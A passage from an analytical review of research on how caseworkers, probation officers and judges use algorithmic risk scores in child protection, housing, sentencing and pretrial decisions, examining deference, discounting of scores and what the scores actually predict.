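Disagreement produced the longest discussions. Caseworkers often guessed the score before opening it, much as screeners in Allegheny bet on the score. When the score surprised them, they usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

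Caseworkers also argued that the tool gave too much weight to single facts, such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context. They defended four decisions to close a report by pointing out that the family was already in contact with social workers or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

Some of these arguments were sound. The county had told staff in training that the tool didn't take account of what the caller alleged, so a team could reasonably investigate a report of an injured child despite a low score. But caseworkers applied the criticism selectively. If a score of 19 reflects only old history, then a 2 may reflect only a lack of history, yet a team that wanted to close a report accepted the 2 without comment.

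Dismissing high scores could also put children at risk. When the developers calculated scores for reports from 2016 and early 2017, they found that the county had closed the reports on more than 40 percent of children who would have scored 20. Of those children, 27 percent were reported again and went into care within two years. The transcripts don't include what later happened to the families, so they can't show whether the teams were right about which scores to dismiss.

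### Two decisions that changed

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. The first alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information, and the team had decided to close it. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to take the child's cuts more seriously. When a colleague replied that the cuts could have come from scratching, the caseworker answered that nobody had ruled out abuse, and the team decided to investigate.

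The second report alleged sexual abuse. The team had decided to close it because the agency already had another report open on the same child. The score was 20, and one caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable". The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report about the new concerns and proposed combining the two reports into one investigation. The agency was already reviewing the family's case, so the main effect of the score was that those colleagues got the new information.

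In both discussions, the teams went back to evidence they already had and found reasons for concern in it, which does not look like simple deference. In Allegheny, by contrast, the screener who changed a recommendation explained only, "I have to recommend it."

Dividing the two changes by all 207 reports gives about 1 percent, which understates the score's influence because some of the teams had no score to respond to. If, for example, 100 reports had a visible score and 20 of those scores clearly differed from the team's judgment, the score would have changed two of those 20 decisions, or 10 percent. The real rate could be higher or lower.

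The transcripts are less useful for detecting influence the score had before a team opened it. A caseworker who expects a family with 29 earlier reports to score high may argue for an investigation before anyone opens the tool. The score could also affect decisions after the meeting, because the county planned for senior staff to review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to close. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score".

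### What the regression can show

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores. They used a logit regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation change with each additional point. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point was associated with about 2 percent lower odds, and chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large. They had expected to find no clear association if teams explained away scores they disagreed with, and they took the result as confirmation.

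The result is too imprecise to establish that there was no association. The rounded figures give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, on a scale from 1 to 20. If teams investigated half the reports with a score of 1, the interval is consistent with investigation rates of about 13 to 75 percent for those with a score of 20. The model as reported also assumes that each point has the same effect, while the transcripts suggest that caseworkers paid attention mainly to extreme scores.

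Even a precise estimate wouldn't directly measure the score's influence on decisions. Teams read much of the same family history that the tool used, so their decisions could have tracked the score closely without anyone looking at it. Before the launch, decisions didn't closely track the scores the tool would have given. In the developers' data from 2016 and early 2017, the county investigated 46 percent of children who would have scored 1 and fewer than 60 percent of those who would have scored 20. A weak association after the launch could therefore mean that little had changed, but it doesn't rule out influence.

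For example, suppose a team would have investigated five of ten high-scoring reports without seeing the scores. The scores prompt it to reread all ten, and it replaces one of the five with another. It still investigates five, so the regression doesn't change, but two families are treated differently. Something like this may have happened in another Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that access to a score there barely changed the relationship between scores and investigations but changed which children the county investigated. Teams there saw the score before they deliberated, so it may have had more chance to affect what they paid attention to.

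The larger trial in Douglas County is a better test because it compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't. It found suggestive evidence that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, which fits the two changed decisions.

The conclusion is also limited because caseworkers in the recordings were still learning to use the tool. With experience, they might have come to trust it more or stopped discussing it. In Allegheny, workers who had used a similar tool for years thought they disagreed with it less than before, but managers there also reviewed overrides every month. In the Douglas County recordings, the tool was new, and teams saw it last and could reject it without much trouble.

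### Criticism without resistance

Caseworkers criticised individual scores, but Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. Teams opened it when the procedure required it and took very high and very low scores seriously when these supported their decision. Nobody in the transcripts described it as a threat to professional authority or tried to stop colleagues from using it. Earlier research on police and courts, by contrast, found staff who stalled on using such tools or openly opposed them.

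The paper suggests that it may have been too early for resistance to develop, and notes that child welfare caseworkers tend to have short careers and much less institutional power than judges. Another likely reason is that the tool did little to constrain them. A caseworker who can explain away a score of 19 in half a minute has no need to oppose it. Caseworkers with deeper objections might also have kept quiet on camera.

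This makes the finding less reassuring for an agency that wants the score to affect decisions. Staff can accept a tool in principle and follow the procedure while discounting most of the scores that might change their minds. Suppose 100 reports have visible scores. The team ignores 35 because they fall in the middle, and another 50 agree with what it has already decided. Only 15 scores conflict with the team's decision, and it explains away 13 of them. Requiring staff to open the tool every time would not change the result, because they already do.

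Eiermann and colleagues argue that this kind of discounting limits how large a tool's effect can be, which could help explain why other studies find modest effects. Eiermann (2024), for instance, found that across 121 counties, adopting such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment by only about 1 percent. The explanation is plausible, but that study concerned a later stage than screening. The limit also applies only to decisions that change because a team accepts a score that conflicts with its own judgment. A score could also affect decisions by prompting a team to reread the family's history, which their argument doesn't cover.

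*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It uses national child protection records from 2010 to 2023 and finds that agencies confirmed maltreatment substantially less often after adopting predictive screening, without carrying out more investigations. It attributes this to workers under time pressure defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation. That may happen in some agencies, but the records don't include the workers' discussions. In Douglas County, where researchers could hear the discussions, the teams took time to argue and usually kept their own decision.

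## What risk scores predict and what workers believe they predict

Workers in Allegheny and Douglas Counties called risk scores too high, too low or about right. Whether those judgments were justified depends on what the scores mean, which many of the workers understood only roughly.

### The event behind the number

The Allegheny and Douglas County scores now both predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years of a report. Vaithianathan and colleagues considered four outcomes before choosing this one for Douglas. In 2024, Allegheny County DHS defined this outcome as safety problems so serious that a judge orders the child's removal.

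Both tools predict removal, a recorded event that developers use as a proxy for abuse. They can't train a model on abuse itself because abuse that nobody discovers leaves no record.

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool used two proxies. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), one model estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home if the county investigated the report. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the report.

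The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. In an example from Allegheny County DHS, the older of two children scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. The screen didn't show that the 15 was for another report or that the highest removal score was 12. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains that only the removal score could make an investigation "mandatory". Two reports could therefore both show a 19 when only one was labeled mandatory.

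The county dropped the second model in late 2018. Repeated reports often come from parents in a custody dispute. Racial disparities are also larger in reporting than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to overrepresent Black children. A comparison with hospital records also suggested that the second model added nothing useful to the first.

The remaining prediction still depends on the decision the screener is about to make. The designers had 82,211 records, each covering one child on one report, but trained the second version only on the 45,801 from reports the county had investigated. So, strictly, the score estimates how likely the child is to be removed *if* the county investigates.

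### Rank, probability and present danger

A score of 20 means that a child's estimated chance of removal ranks in the top 5% among the reported children used to build the scale. The score doesn't indicate how large that chance is.

In the Douglas County figures, the chance that a reported child will be removed from home within two years is below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. If there were 2,000 reported children, with 100 at each score, about 35 of those who scored 20 would be removed. Most children with the highest possible score are therefore not removed, even if the scores are accurate. Fewer than 40 of the 800 children who scored from 1 to 8 would be removed, but that could still be about as many as in the top group, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a child is safe. Scores also aren't proportional to the chance of removal, which is more than seven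 times as high at 20 as at 8, although the score is only two and a half times as high.

The designers tested how well the second version of Allegheny's tool ranked children by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of children, one later removed from home and one not, the removed child has the higher predicted risk about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Each score in Allegheny covers 5 percent of the child records, so scores of 18 or more should cover 15 percent of those records. But 24 percent of reports met the county's high-risk rule, probably because each report takes the score of its highest-scoring child. A family with four children therefore has four chances to reach 18.

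A score that estimates the chance of removal within two years does not measure whether a child is in danger now. Suppose a caller says that a toddler is alone in a locked flat tonight. The family moved to the county last month, has no records there, and scores 2. Another caller says that a 15-year-old has stopped going to school. His family has a dozen earlier reports and scores 20. The agency should send someone to the toddler first, even though both scores may be good estimates of removal. Neither tool would account for the locked door, because each takes at most a category such as "neglect" from an allegation.

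### Beliefs about the score in Allegheny

Kawakami and colleagues compared what workers in Allegheny believed about the tool with the county's published descriptions of it. Most of the beliefs were at least partly right.

| What workers believed | What the published descriptions show |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children score higher | Largely correct |
| More people on a report raise the score | Correct for parents, alleged perpetrators and victims; a larger number of children lowers it |
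| Criminal and mental health records raise the score | Correct for juvenile probation; mixed for mental health |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | Out of date, because the county dropped benefit records in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong since 2018 |

The entry on family size is less of a mistake than it looks. A screener who expects a large family to score high may usually be right, even though the model's weight for the number of children is negative. That weight gives the effect of an additional child when all other facts stay the same, but screeners see whole families. A report with more children may also list more adults and more earlier reports, and it includes more children who could set the highest score.

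Workers may have been wrong that the model used benefits data but still right that families on benefits tended to score high, since other records could raise those families' scores. Workers noticed that poor families and families of colour tended to score high, but they couldn't tell whether the model used poverty and race directly or other facts correlated with them.

Even outside researchers can miss changes to a model. Kawakami and colleagues describe another report as one of the outcomes the tool predicts, though the county had dropped that outcome years before they published.

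These beliefs mattered because workers used them to decide whether a score was too high. If a screener thought repeated reports had raised the score, and that the reports came from feuding parents, she might disregard the score. This is sensible if she is right about both. But the model used many facts, and one screener admitted that staff could easily assume a single factor "has to be driving the score". Another had noticed that a long history doesn't always produce a high score.

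Sometimes a worker knew enough to judge whether a person's records should count. One screener gave the example of a father who hasn't seen his 15-year-old son since the boy was three. The father's history would still affect the score, because the tool didn't account for his connection to the child. In other cases the screener didn't know whether a relative lived with the child or had any contact, so she couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected a real risk.

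### Beliefs about the score in Douglas

During three hours of training, Douglas County told caseworkers that the tool used child welfare and public benefit records. Some told colleagues that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the tool used. One explained a high score by saying "there's a lot of risk factors", a reason that could apply to almost any scored form.

Teams often assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but Eiermann and colleagues point out that the model had no criminal justice data. The mistake was easy to make, since teams read the parents' court records at the start of each discussion. The assumption would have been correct in Allegheny, where the model did use jail records.

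This mistake could lead a team to ignore useful information. Suppose a father has a conviction for assault, and the score is 16. The team decides that the conviction explains the score, and ignores the score because it has already considered the conviction. But the 16 comes entirely from other records, such as earlier reports about the children, so the team has counted two separate reasons for concern as one.

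Eiermann and colleagues offer two possible reasons why teams discussed the score but not the chance of removal shown beside it. The score was more prominent, and the chances in the middle of the scale may have been too similar to seem useful. Better training might not have helped. Grimon and Mills report that workers in the other Colorado county knew that the chance of removal didn't rise in proportion to the score, but those workers also seem to have discussed only the score. Teams may have preferred it because a number from 1 to 20 is easy to say in a meeting and people are used to marks out of 20.

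### When an agency predicts its own actions

One Allegheny screener understood well that the score predicts removal, and objected to that target. The screener argued that the risk of removal will always rise with the agency's involvement "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". A judge has to order the removal, but normally hears about the family because the agency has brought the case.

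One objection to risk scores is that they partly predict what the agency will do. Suppose two families have the same problems, but the agency has watched one closely for years. That family has more records and has had more visits at which someone could find grounds for removal, so its children will probably score higher. A high score then leads to another investigation, which makes removal possible and adds to the record. Saxena and Guha cite researchers who argue that this is how agencies' close surveillance and arbitrary decisions become part of scores like Allegheny's.

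The same screener had heard the county describe the tool as a way to find families who might slip through the cracks. But the tool kept flagging families who were already under frequent investigation and who, in the screener's words, were "tripping on every single crack".

In a response published by Allegheny County DHS, the model's designers accept that it may predict the system's response instead of the child's underlying risk. They tested this with records from the hospital that treats most of the county's children. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children who met the high-risk rule as for the rest. The odds were 1.46 times as high for injuries that suggested abuse and 1.71 times as high for suicide-related visits. As a check, the designers also looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score shouldn't predict. The odds were 1.23 times as high,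 a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that high-scoring children come to more harm, and that the score reflects more than the agency's habits. But the differences are modest: if 2 percent of the other children had an injury that suggested abuse, odds 1.46 times as high would mean that about 2.9 percent of the high-risk children did. The designers' figures don't support the "only" in their conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only", because the link with injuries of all kinds was stronger than the link with abusive ones. Among children who weren't Black, the odds of a visit for cancer were also 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, which is unlikely to be chance and is slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. The score may partly reflect poor health or frequent use of the hospital. For Black children, the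 link with abusive injuries was weaker, at 1.23.

Hospital records therefore resolve only part of the screener's objection. They can show that the score is related to harm outside the agency's control, but not how much of a particular child's score of 19 comes from the agency's past attention to the family.

### Housing scores built on hospital and jail records

Allegheny County also has a risk score for people who need housing. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes how it combines three models, each of which estimates the chance of one event in the 12 months after a person's assessment:

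- a stay in jail
- a hospital stay for a mental health or addiction problem, paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
- four or more emergency room visits paid for by Medicaid

Each of the three models produces a score from 1 to 20, and a further step combines these into a single score. The models use county records, while an older assessment, the VI-SPDAT, relied on self-reported answers from an interview. Records have an advantage because people may not want to tell a stranger about an addiction.

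But these targets also depend on contact with institutions. Two men with the same illness might sleep in the same park. One goes to the emergency room every month, and Medicaid pays. The other avoids hospitals or has no Medicaid cover, so neither of the two medical events will be recorded for him, however ill he gets. A model that predicts both men's outcomes correctly will score the first man higher. A housing worker who reads the score as a measure of how badly someone needs a home would underestimate the second man's need.

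A person's rank by risk score matters more in housing than in child protection. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes a county where the homes that became available could serve fewer than half of the homeless people. If a county gives its ten available homes to the ten people with the highest scores, a worker doesn't need the exact probabilities, but she does need to know which events the score predicts. A child protection office has no fixed number of investigations to assign, so it also has to decide how much risk justifies one.

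### Misunderstanding the target or rejecting it

Allegheny's designers deliberately chose a two-year period. Kawakami and colleagues explain that screeners naturally focus on whether a child is safe now, and that the designers wanted the score to make them consider the longer term as well. On this view, a score that repeated the screener's own judgment of the allegation would add little.

The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if someone acts on the long-term risk. Suppose a screener refers a minor allegation for investigation because the score is 19. The investigator, who doesn't see the score in either county, looks into the allegation, finds little, and closes the case. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw this problem in Douglas and wrote that if the purpose of investigating is to offer the family help, the opportunity is lost when the investigator doesn't address prevention. The county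 still withheld the score from investigators to protect their clinical judgment.

Some Allegheny workers liked the idea of considering long-term risk but didn't know how to combine it with their own judgment. Others thought screening decisions shouldn't depend on it at all. One supervisor worried that screeners might mistake the score for a measure of immediate danger, but some screeners clearly knew the difference. One said the risk of removal within two years sometimes didn't feel "super relevant" and had very little to do with immediate safety.

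A screener can trust the score as an estimate of removal and still think that it measures the wrong thing. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* similarly argues that workers may trust the tool to assess one kind of risk and still decide that something else matters more in a particular case. Managers can easily mistake such a view for ignorance or distrust. In a 2018 interview, a deputy director of the department said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust the score was "a process".

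Other remarks are harder to classify. A Douglas caseworker thought a score of 19 was inflated, partly because the child had eventually got home from school that day and nothing in the report suggested malnourishment. The caseworker may have taken the score as a claim about the child's present condition, or may have known that it was about the next two years and thought that only the present mattered.

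A researcher could find out whether workers misunderstand the score or disagree with using it by asking, "If a child scores 20 and is still at home two years later, was the score wrong?" A worker who answers yes has misunderstood the score, since about 65 of every 100 children with that score in Douglas stayed at home. Training could help her. Another worker might answer no, but add that she would still close the report because the child is safe today. She understands what the score predicts but rejects it as a basis for her decision. Managers would have to explain to her why long-term risk should affect that decision, or change either what the score predicts or the policy.

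### Keeping the model's details from staff

Allegheny County told screeners little about the model so that they wouldn't manipulate it. The worry is plausible, since caseworkers in Wisconsin edited their scores, but Allegheny's screeners control far less of the input. They can mainly change the allegation type and the list of people on the report, and they can't change either much without making the report less accurate.

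Secrecy was also a weak protection because the list of variables was published and screeners reran the score themselves. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that secrecy achieved its purpose. It left staff relying on guesses about the score, some of them wrong or out of date. One screener compared using the score to "religious faith", and several said they could use it better if they knew how it worked.

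The county still has a reason to withhold some details. If screeners knew the exact weight of every allegation type, a screener who wanted a report investigated could pick the type that raised the score most. But the county could tell them what event the score predicts, how likely that event is at each score, and which records the model uses, without making it much easier to change the result.

Douglas County told its staff much of this, but teams still assumed that criminal records counted toward the score. A single training session is easy to forget, especially for a caseworker who joins a screening team only on some days. A short note beside the score, such as "does not include court records", would be visible when the team started guessing why the score was high.

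## Interviews and observation in courts and probation offices

A call screener in Allegheny County gets a risk score with one click, but a probation officer has to produce one by interviewing the person on probation and filling in a "risk and needs assessment". This combines a risk checklist with a list of problems, such as addiction, that might lead him back to crime. In theory, the results guide how often he sees his officer and what treatment she refers him to.

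For *Misalignment in Supervision* (2015), Viglione, Rudes and Taxman interviewed and observed officers in two adult probation settings. The officers nearly always completed the assessment but rarely linked the scores to important decisions about supervision. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile *Danielle Rudes*, officers also administered the assessment in different ways and took no interest in its background.

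This symbolic compliance was an office routine, but the officers still discussed the risks and needs on the form indirectly, in long conversations of 20 to 45 minutes and quick ones of three to ten. An officer who hears that a man has started drinking again may refer him for treatment without looking at the form, even if drinking is on it. So although the scores seldom guided decisions, the decisions may sometimes have matched them.

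*The Risk-Need-Responsivity Model* (2019) reports a similar pattern from 1,084 hours of ethnographic data. Officers rarely used the assessment for supervision decisions, case plans or treatment referrals. The study also discusses perceived liability. An officer who expects blame after a serious crime might watch a low-risk person closely, regardless of the assessment.

A national survey gives a less bleak picture. In *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, Miller and Maloney (2013) focused on community corrections staff whose agencies required them to complete a tool and base decisions on it. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. About half were "substantive" compliers, who filled in the tool carefully and honestly and tended to use it. The rest were "formal" compliers, who filled it in but often made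 decisions that didn't match the result, and some of them manipulated the entries.

The survey covers far more workplaces than the observations, but it relies on staff's accounts of their own conduct. Few people would falsely admit to ignoring a required tool, so the true share of formal compliers may be higher than half. Miller and Maloney also found that compliance was related to staff's belief in such tools, to monitoring and training, to how fair staff thought their agency's procedures were, and to how much confidence the agency showed in its tool. These relationships could run in either direction; for example, staff may come to believe in a tool by using it.

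### Keeping a tool at a distance

Christin found the same gap between intended and actual effects in criminal courts and newsrooms. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), she calls it "decoupling" and describes how legal professionals and web journalists limited algorithms' impact on their work by dragging their feet, gaming the tools or criticising them openly.

These strategies have different consequences. A prosecutor who doesn't read a score affects only her own decision, whereas an official who manipulates the entries also changes what everyone else sees. Open criticism may lead to a better tool.

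*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), a study of Pennsylvania judges, summarises how Christin and Sarah Brayne explained resistance to predictive tools in courts and police departments. In their account, staff felt threatened because managers could use the tools to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They also proposed that the tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. Pruss found some support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers had enormous discretion over the background reports they wrote for judges. In one county, these reports even recommended a sentence.

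### A label that Pennsylvania's judges didn't read

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It adds up points for facts such as age, gender, earlier convictions and type of offence. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, indicates the risk of reconviction within three years of release from prison.

The judge never sees the total. A small box on the sentencing form contains "NA" for a defendant of typical risk and "Additional Information" for one of low or high risk. A 55-year-old first offender and a 20-year-old with several convictions could therefore get the same label.

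The "Additional Information" box contains a suggestion to order a pre-sentence investigation, a report on the defendant's background. So the tool could change a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and chose an alternative to the usual sentence because of it.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as probation officers and current and former staff of the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which developed the tool. (She gives the total as 23, but the groups she lists add up to 22.) Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked her to show them where it was on the form, and one didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

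Only 17 percent of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. She argues that those who agreed probably knew more about risk assessment than most, which would make neglect of the tool even more common among the others. This seems right, since some judges declined because they knew nothing about the tool. Judges can also be wrong about what influences them, as one Allegheny screener was. But the Commission's own analysis, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

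Pruss traces the neglect to how the courts and the Commission worked. Judges already had settled habits for ordering reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny Counties, the reports contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant.

The Commission had also removed information that judges might have used. An earlier version of the tool showed them the risk score and how it compared with other people's. The Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly negative, and many critics feared that the tool would worsen racial bias. Dropping the score and the comparison made the tool less objectionable but also less informative. More than half of the judges told Pruss that they would have preferred different information, and one simply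 wanted the box to give the risk as high, moderate or low.

Few judges learned how the tool worked. The Commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Judicial training also had wider problems. For example, one judge was attending an online training session in the background during the interview with Pruss.

Pruss argues that these conditions explain the neglect better than distrust of algorithms or fear of managerial control. Most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion, and a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Even of the four judges who were enthusiastic about such tools, only one regularly consulted this one. Some preferred a more detailed assessment that their county's probation officers already included in the reports.

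Her argument that distrust is a secondary cause is weaker than her case for the other causes. It rests partly on judges raising distrust later in the interview, but her interview guide left general questions about risk assessment until near the end. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and one said within ten seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Still, distrust can't be the whole explanation, because a judge who has never noticed the box isn't ignoring it out of distrust.

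The tool remains in place despite this neglect. Pennsylvania Statutes still required the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to have a sentencing risk tool in 2026, and the Commission's *Risk Assessment* page still lists the 2020 version. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) also describes it in the present tense, as a guide to which cases need further evaluation. Judges may have become more familiar with the tool since Pruss's interviews, but its continued existence is not evidence that they use it.

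### Scores cited when they help

Judges at pretrial hearings have more reason to want a score. Within days of an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to detain the defendant until trial or release him, with or without conditions such as bail or electronic monitoring. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied these hearings in four large urban courts, where the most commonly reported length was five minutes. One judge said the reports arrived as the hearing began.

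Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges assigned to the hearings and observed one of the courts for 50 hours. Many judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, although the study began with the assumption that judges would do only one or the other.

Judge Brown said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reasons behind it and considered whether he agreed. But he found scores most useful when he hadn't prepared and had no time to read the file. He also used the score to guess what the prosecutor would ask for. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores most useful and saw little value in those in the middle, much like the child protection workers in Allegheny and Douglas Counties.

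Brown turns to the score because there is no time to think, which is nearly the opposite of how some researchers hope judges will use it. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three jurisdictions for *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021) and suggested that a score could make a judge stop and question a hunch, but they didn't test whether it does.

Judges also set scores aside when they thought the tool misjudged the danger. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His long criminal record gave him a high score, but she rejected the recommendation for strict conditions. She also worried that the tool left out weapons, especially guns with high-capacity magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched a public defender argue before her for release because of the defendant's low score. Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, citing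 a high-capacity magazine. The observation supports what she had said in the interview, at least for that kind of case.

Judges also used the score when explaining their decisions to others. Judge Hall admitted that judges sometimes cited it to justify a decision that a victim opposed, such as setting bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. In the court Esthappan observed, judges usually opened by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a brief reason.

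This is strategic citation, in which a decision-maker cites a score to defend a decision, whether or not the score helped her reach it. Unlike an assessment that sits unused in a probation file, the score is used, but mainly to justify the decision to other people. A researcher who counted how often judges mentioned scores would greatly overestimate the scores' influence on decisions. Agreement between decisions and scores can mislead in the same way, as at the invented Birch office. This makes it hard to interpret a national survey, cited by Esthappan, in which 79 percent of judges always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations.

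Esthappan concludes that selective citation helped judges justify harsh decisions. Judges do have an incentive to detain, because releasing a high-risk defendant who then hurts someone may make the news, while detaining a low-risk defendant draws no similar scrutiny. But only some of the quoted examples support this conclusion, since Hall cited scores to avoid detention and Garcia discounted a high score. Esthappan acknowledges that the study didn't systematically measure effects on release decisions, so it can't show how often the scores helped judges justify detention they would otherwise have found hard to defend.

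### Lawyers' arguments in New Jersey

In New Jersey, judges can receive conflicting official advice about the same defendant. Robson explains that the state's risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, produces scores, while a separate Decision Making Framework produces a recommendation about release. For certain listed crimes, the framework must recommend "No Release" regardless of the score. State law requires judges to weigh the scores and the framework together with the lawyers' arguments.

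Suppose a man with no record is accused of a crime on the list. His score is low, but the framework recommends detention. His lawyer relies on the score and the prosecutor relies on the framework. Whatever the judge decides, she follows one piece of official advice and rejects another, so it isn't clear what would count as an override.

Robson describes two ways lawyers challenged the tools. They disputed the variables, the calculation or the accuracy for a particular defendant, or they argued that the court was using the tools improperly even if the calculation was right. Lawyers interpreted the algorithm differently from case to case, depending on what they wanted to prove.

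Using data from more than 560 cases, Robson found that judges' decisions followed patterns related to conflicts between the score and the framework. Judges followed the expected patterns less often in the rare cases where lawyers didn't make certain arguments, which suggests that a score matters partly because lawyers use it in their arguments. But those cases may have been unusual in other ways. For example, a prosecutor might stay silent because the evidence is weak, and the judge might release the defendant for the same reason.

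Robson calls New Jersey's rules "institutional algorithmic aversion" because the legislature required the tool but also wrote scepticism about it into the law. A judge there could be comfortable with algorithms and still give the score limited weight, because the law requires her to consider other views of risk.

### Why the tools met different fates

The tools differed in how they reached the decision-maker and in who could notice whether she used them.

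| Tool | How it reaches the decision-maker | Who could notice non-use | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation assessment | The officer completes it herself | Managers, if they check decisions as well as forms | Officers filed it and seldom used it |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | A label appears on a form | Almost nobody | Judges ignored it |
| Pretrial scores in four courts | A pretrial officer presents it | Lawyers and others at the hearing | Judges cited it when it helped |
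| New Jersey's pretrial tool | It comes with a separate recommendation | Lawyers on both sides | Its weight depended partly on lawyers' arguments |

Professional status doesn't fully explain these differences, although high status makes it easier to ignore a tool. Judges in Pennsylvania ignored the label, while judges in the four courts Esthappan studied cited scores. Probation officers have much less independence than judges, but they also set their scores aside. Some of the journalists Christin studied, who had no judicial independence to protect, did the same.

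Workflow explains more of the difference in how people use scores. A judge gets the pretrial score when she has a few minutes and little other information. She gets Pennsylvania's label at sentencing, when she usually knows more about the case, and following it means waiting for a report. A probation officer keeps talking to the person for months after completing the form, so what she hears may soon seem more relevant than the score. People therefore seem to use a score more readily when it saves them work than when it creates more. But workflow can't explain why the same judge cites the score in one five-minute hearing and dismisses it in the next.

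Supervision probably explains why probation officers, like the English social workers with deadlines, complete forms they don't use. The evidence on whether monitoring also encourages use is mixed. Miller and Maloney found that monitoring was related to compliance, whereas Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where tools also helped managers watch their staff. Perceived fairness may account for the difference, since staff may accept checks from managers they trust and try to defeat the same checks from managers they don't. Workers can also ignore a tool that isn't used to monitor them. Pruss found no sign that anyone was using Pennsylvania's tool to monitor judges, who ignored it anyway.

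Public accountability best explains why judges cite scores aloud. A judge who worries about press criticism can point to a number that everyone in the courtroom has heard. Pennsylvania's small label doesn't give judges that defense. Judges appeared more concerned about how the public would judge their use of scores in the two courts where bail reform had become a political issue than in the two where judges stood for re-election. Four courts are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a current controversy can put as much pressure on a judge as an election.

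### Does neglect protect defendants?

Judges' neglect of the risk tool probably helped some low-risk defendants in Pennsylvania. These defendants often face only minor sentences, but a pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer. Someone who would have gone home after the hearing could instead spend two months in jail waiting for a report that was supposed to help him. One judge refused to make defendants wait "because some computer program said so." Judges could also mistake "Additional Information" for a warning that a low-risk defendant was dangerous.

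Probation departments also benefited, since they had feared a large number of requests for reports. Before adopting the tool, the Commission asked in the Pennsylvania Bulletin whether the tool's use should depend on funding for the reports, but according to Pruss, the departments got no additional resources.

But because the tool was neglected, whether a defendant gets a report still depends heavily on the county and the judge, which the tool was meant to change. Some defendants may have missed the chance of an alternative to prison, though this loss was probably small, because judges told Pruss that the reports rarely changed a sentence.

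Pruss uses the case to argue for abolishing recidivism risk tools. Her reasons are that they take money and effort to develop and haven't shown significant benefits, while measures such as ending cash bail have better evidence of reducing prison populations. Pennsylvania illustrates the effort involved, since the state spent nearly a decade developing a tool that changed nothing. But the case is weak evidence about whether a tool that judges did read could help. Campaigners had also helped to weaken Pennsylvania's tool, and they counted the weaker version as a victory.

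The harm from probation officers ignoring risk assessments is harder to judge. A low-risk person may have to report more often than necessary, and someone with an addiction may not get treatment. But *The link between risk assessment and management*, a summary of a research review, reports insufficient evidence that such tools directly reduce violence or reoffending. The tools seem to improve risk management more when agencies introduce them carefully and train staff to use the results.

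Ignoring a tool's recommendations selectively can do more harm than ignoring the tool altogether. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges rejected recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so the tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. In Virginia, however, judges spared young people some of the longer sentences that strict adherence to a sentencing tool would have produced.

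## Jobseeker profiling in public employment offices

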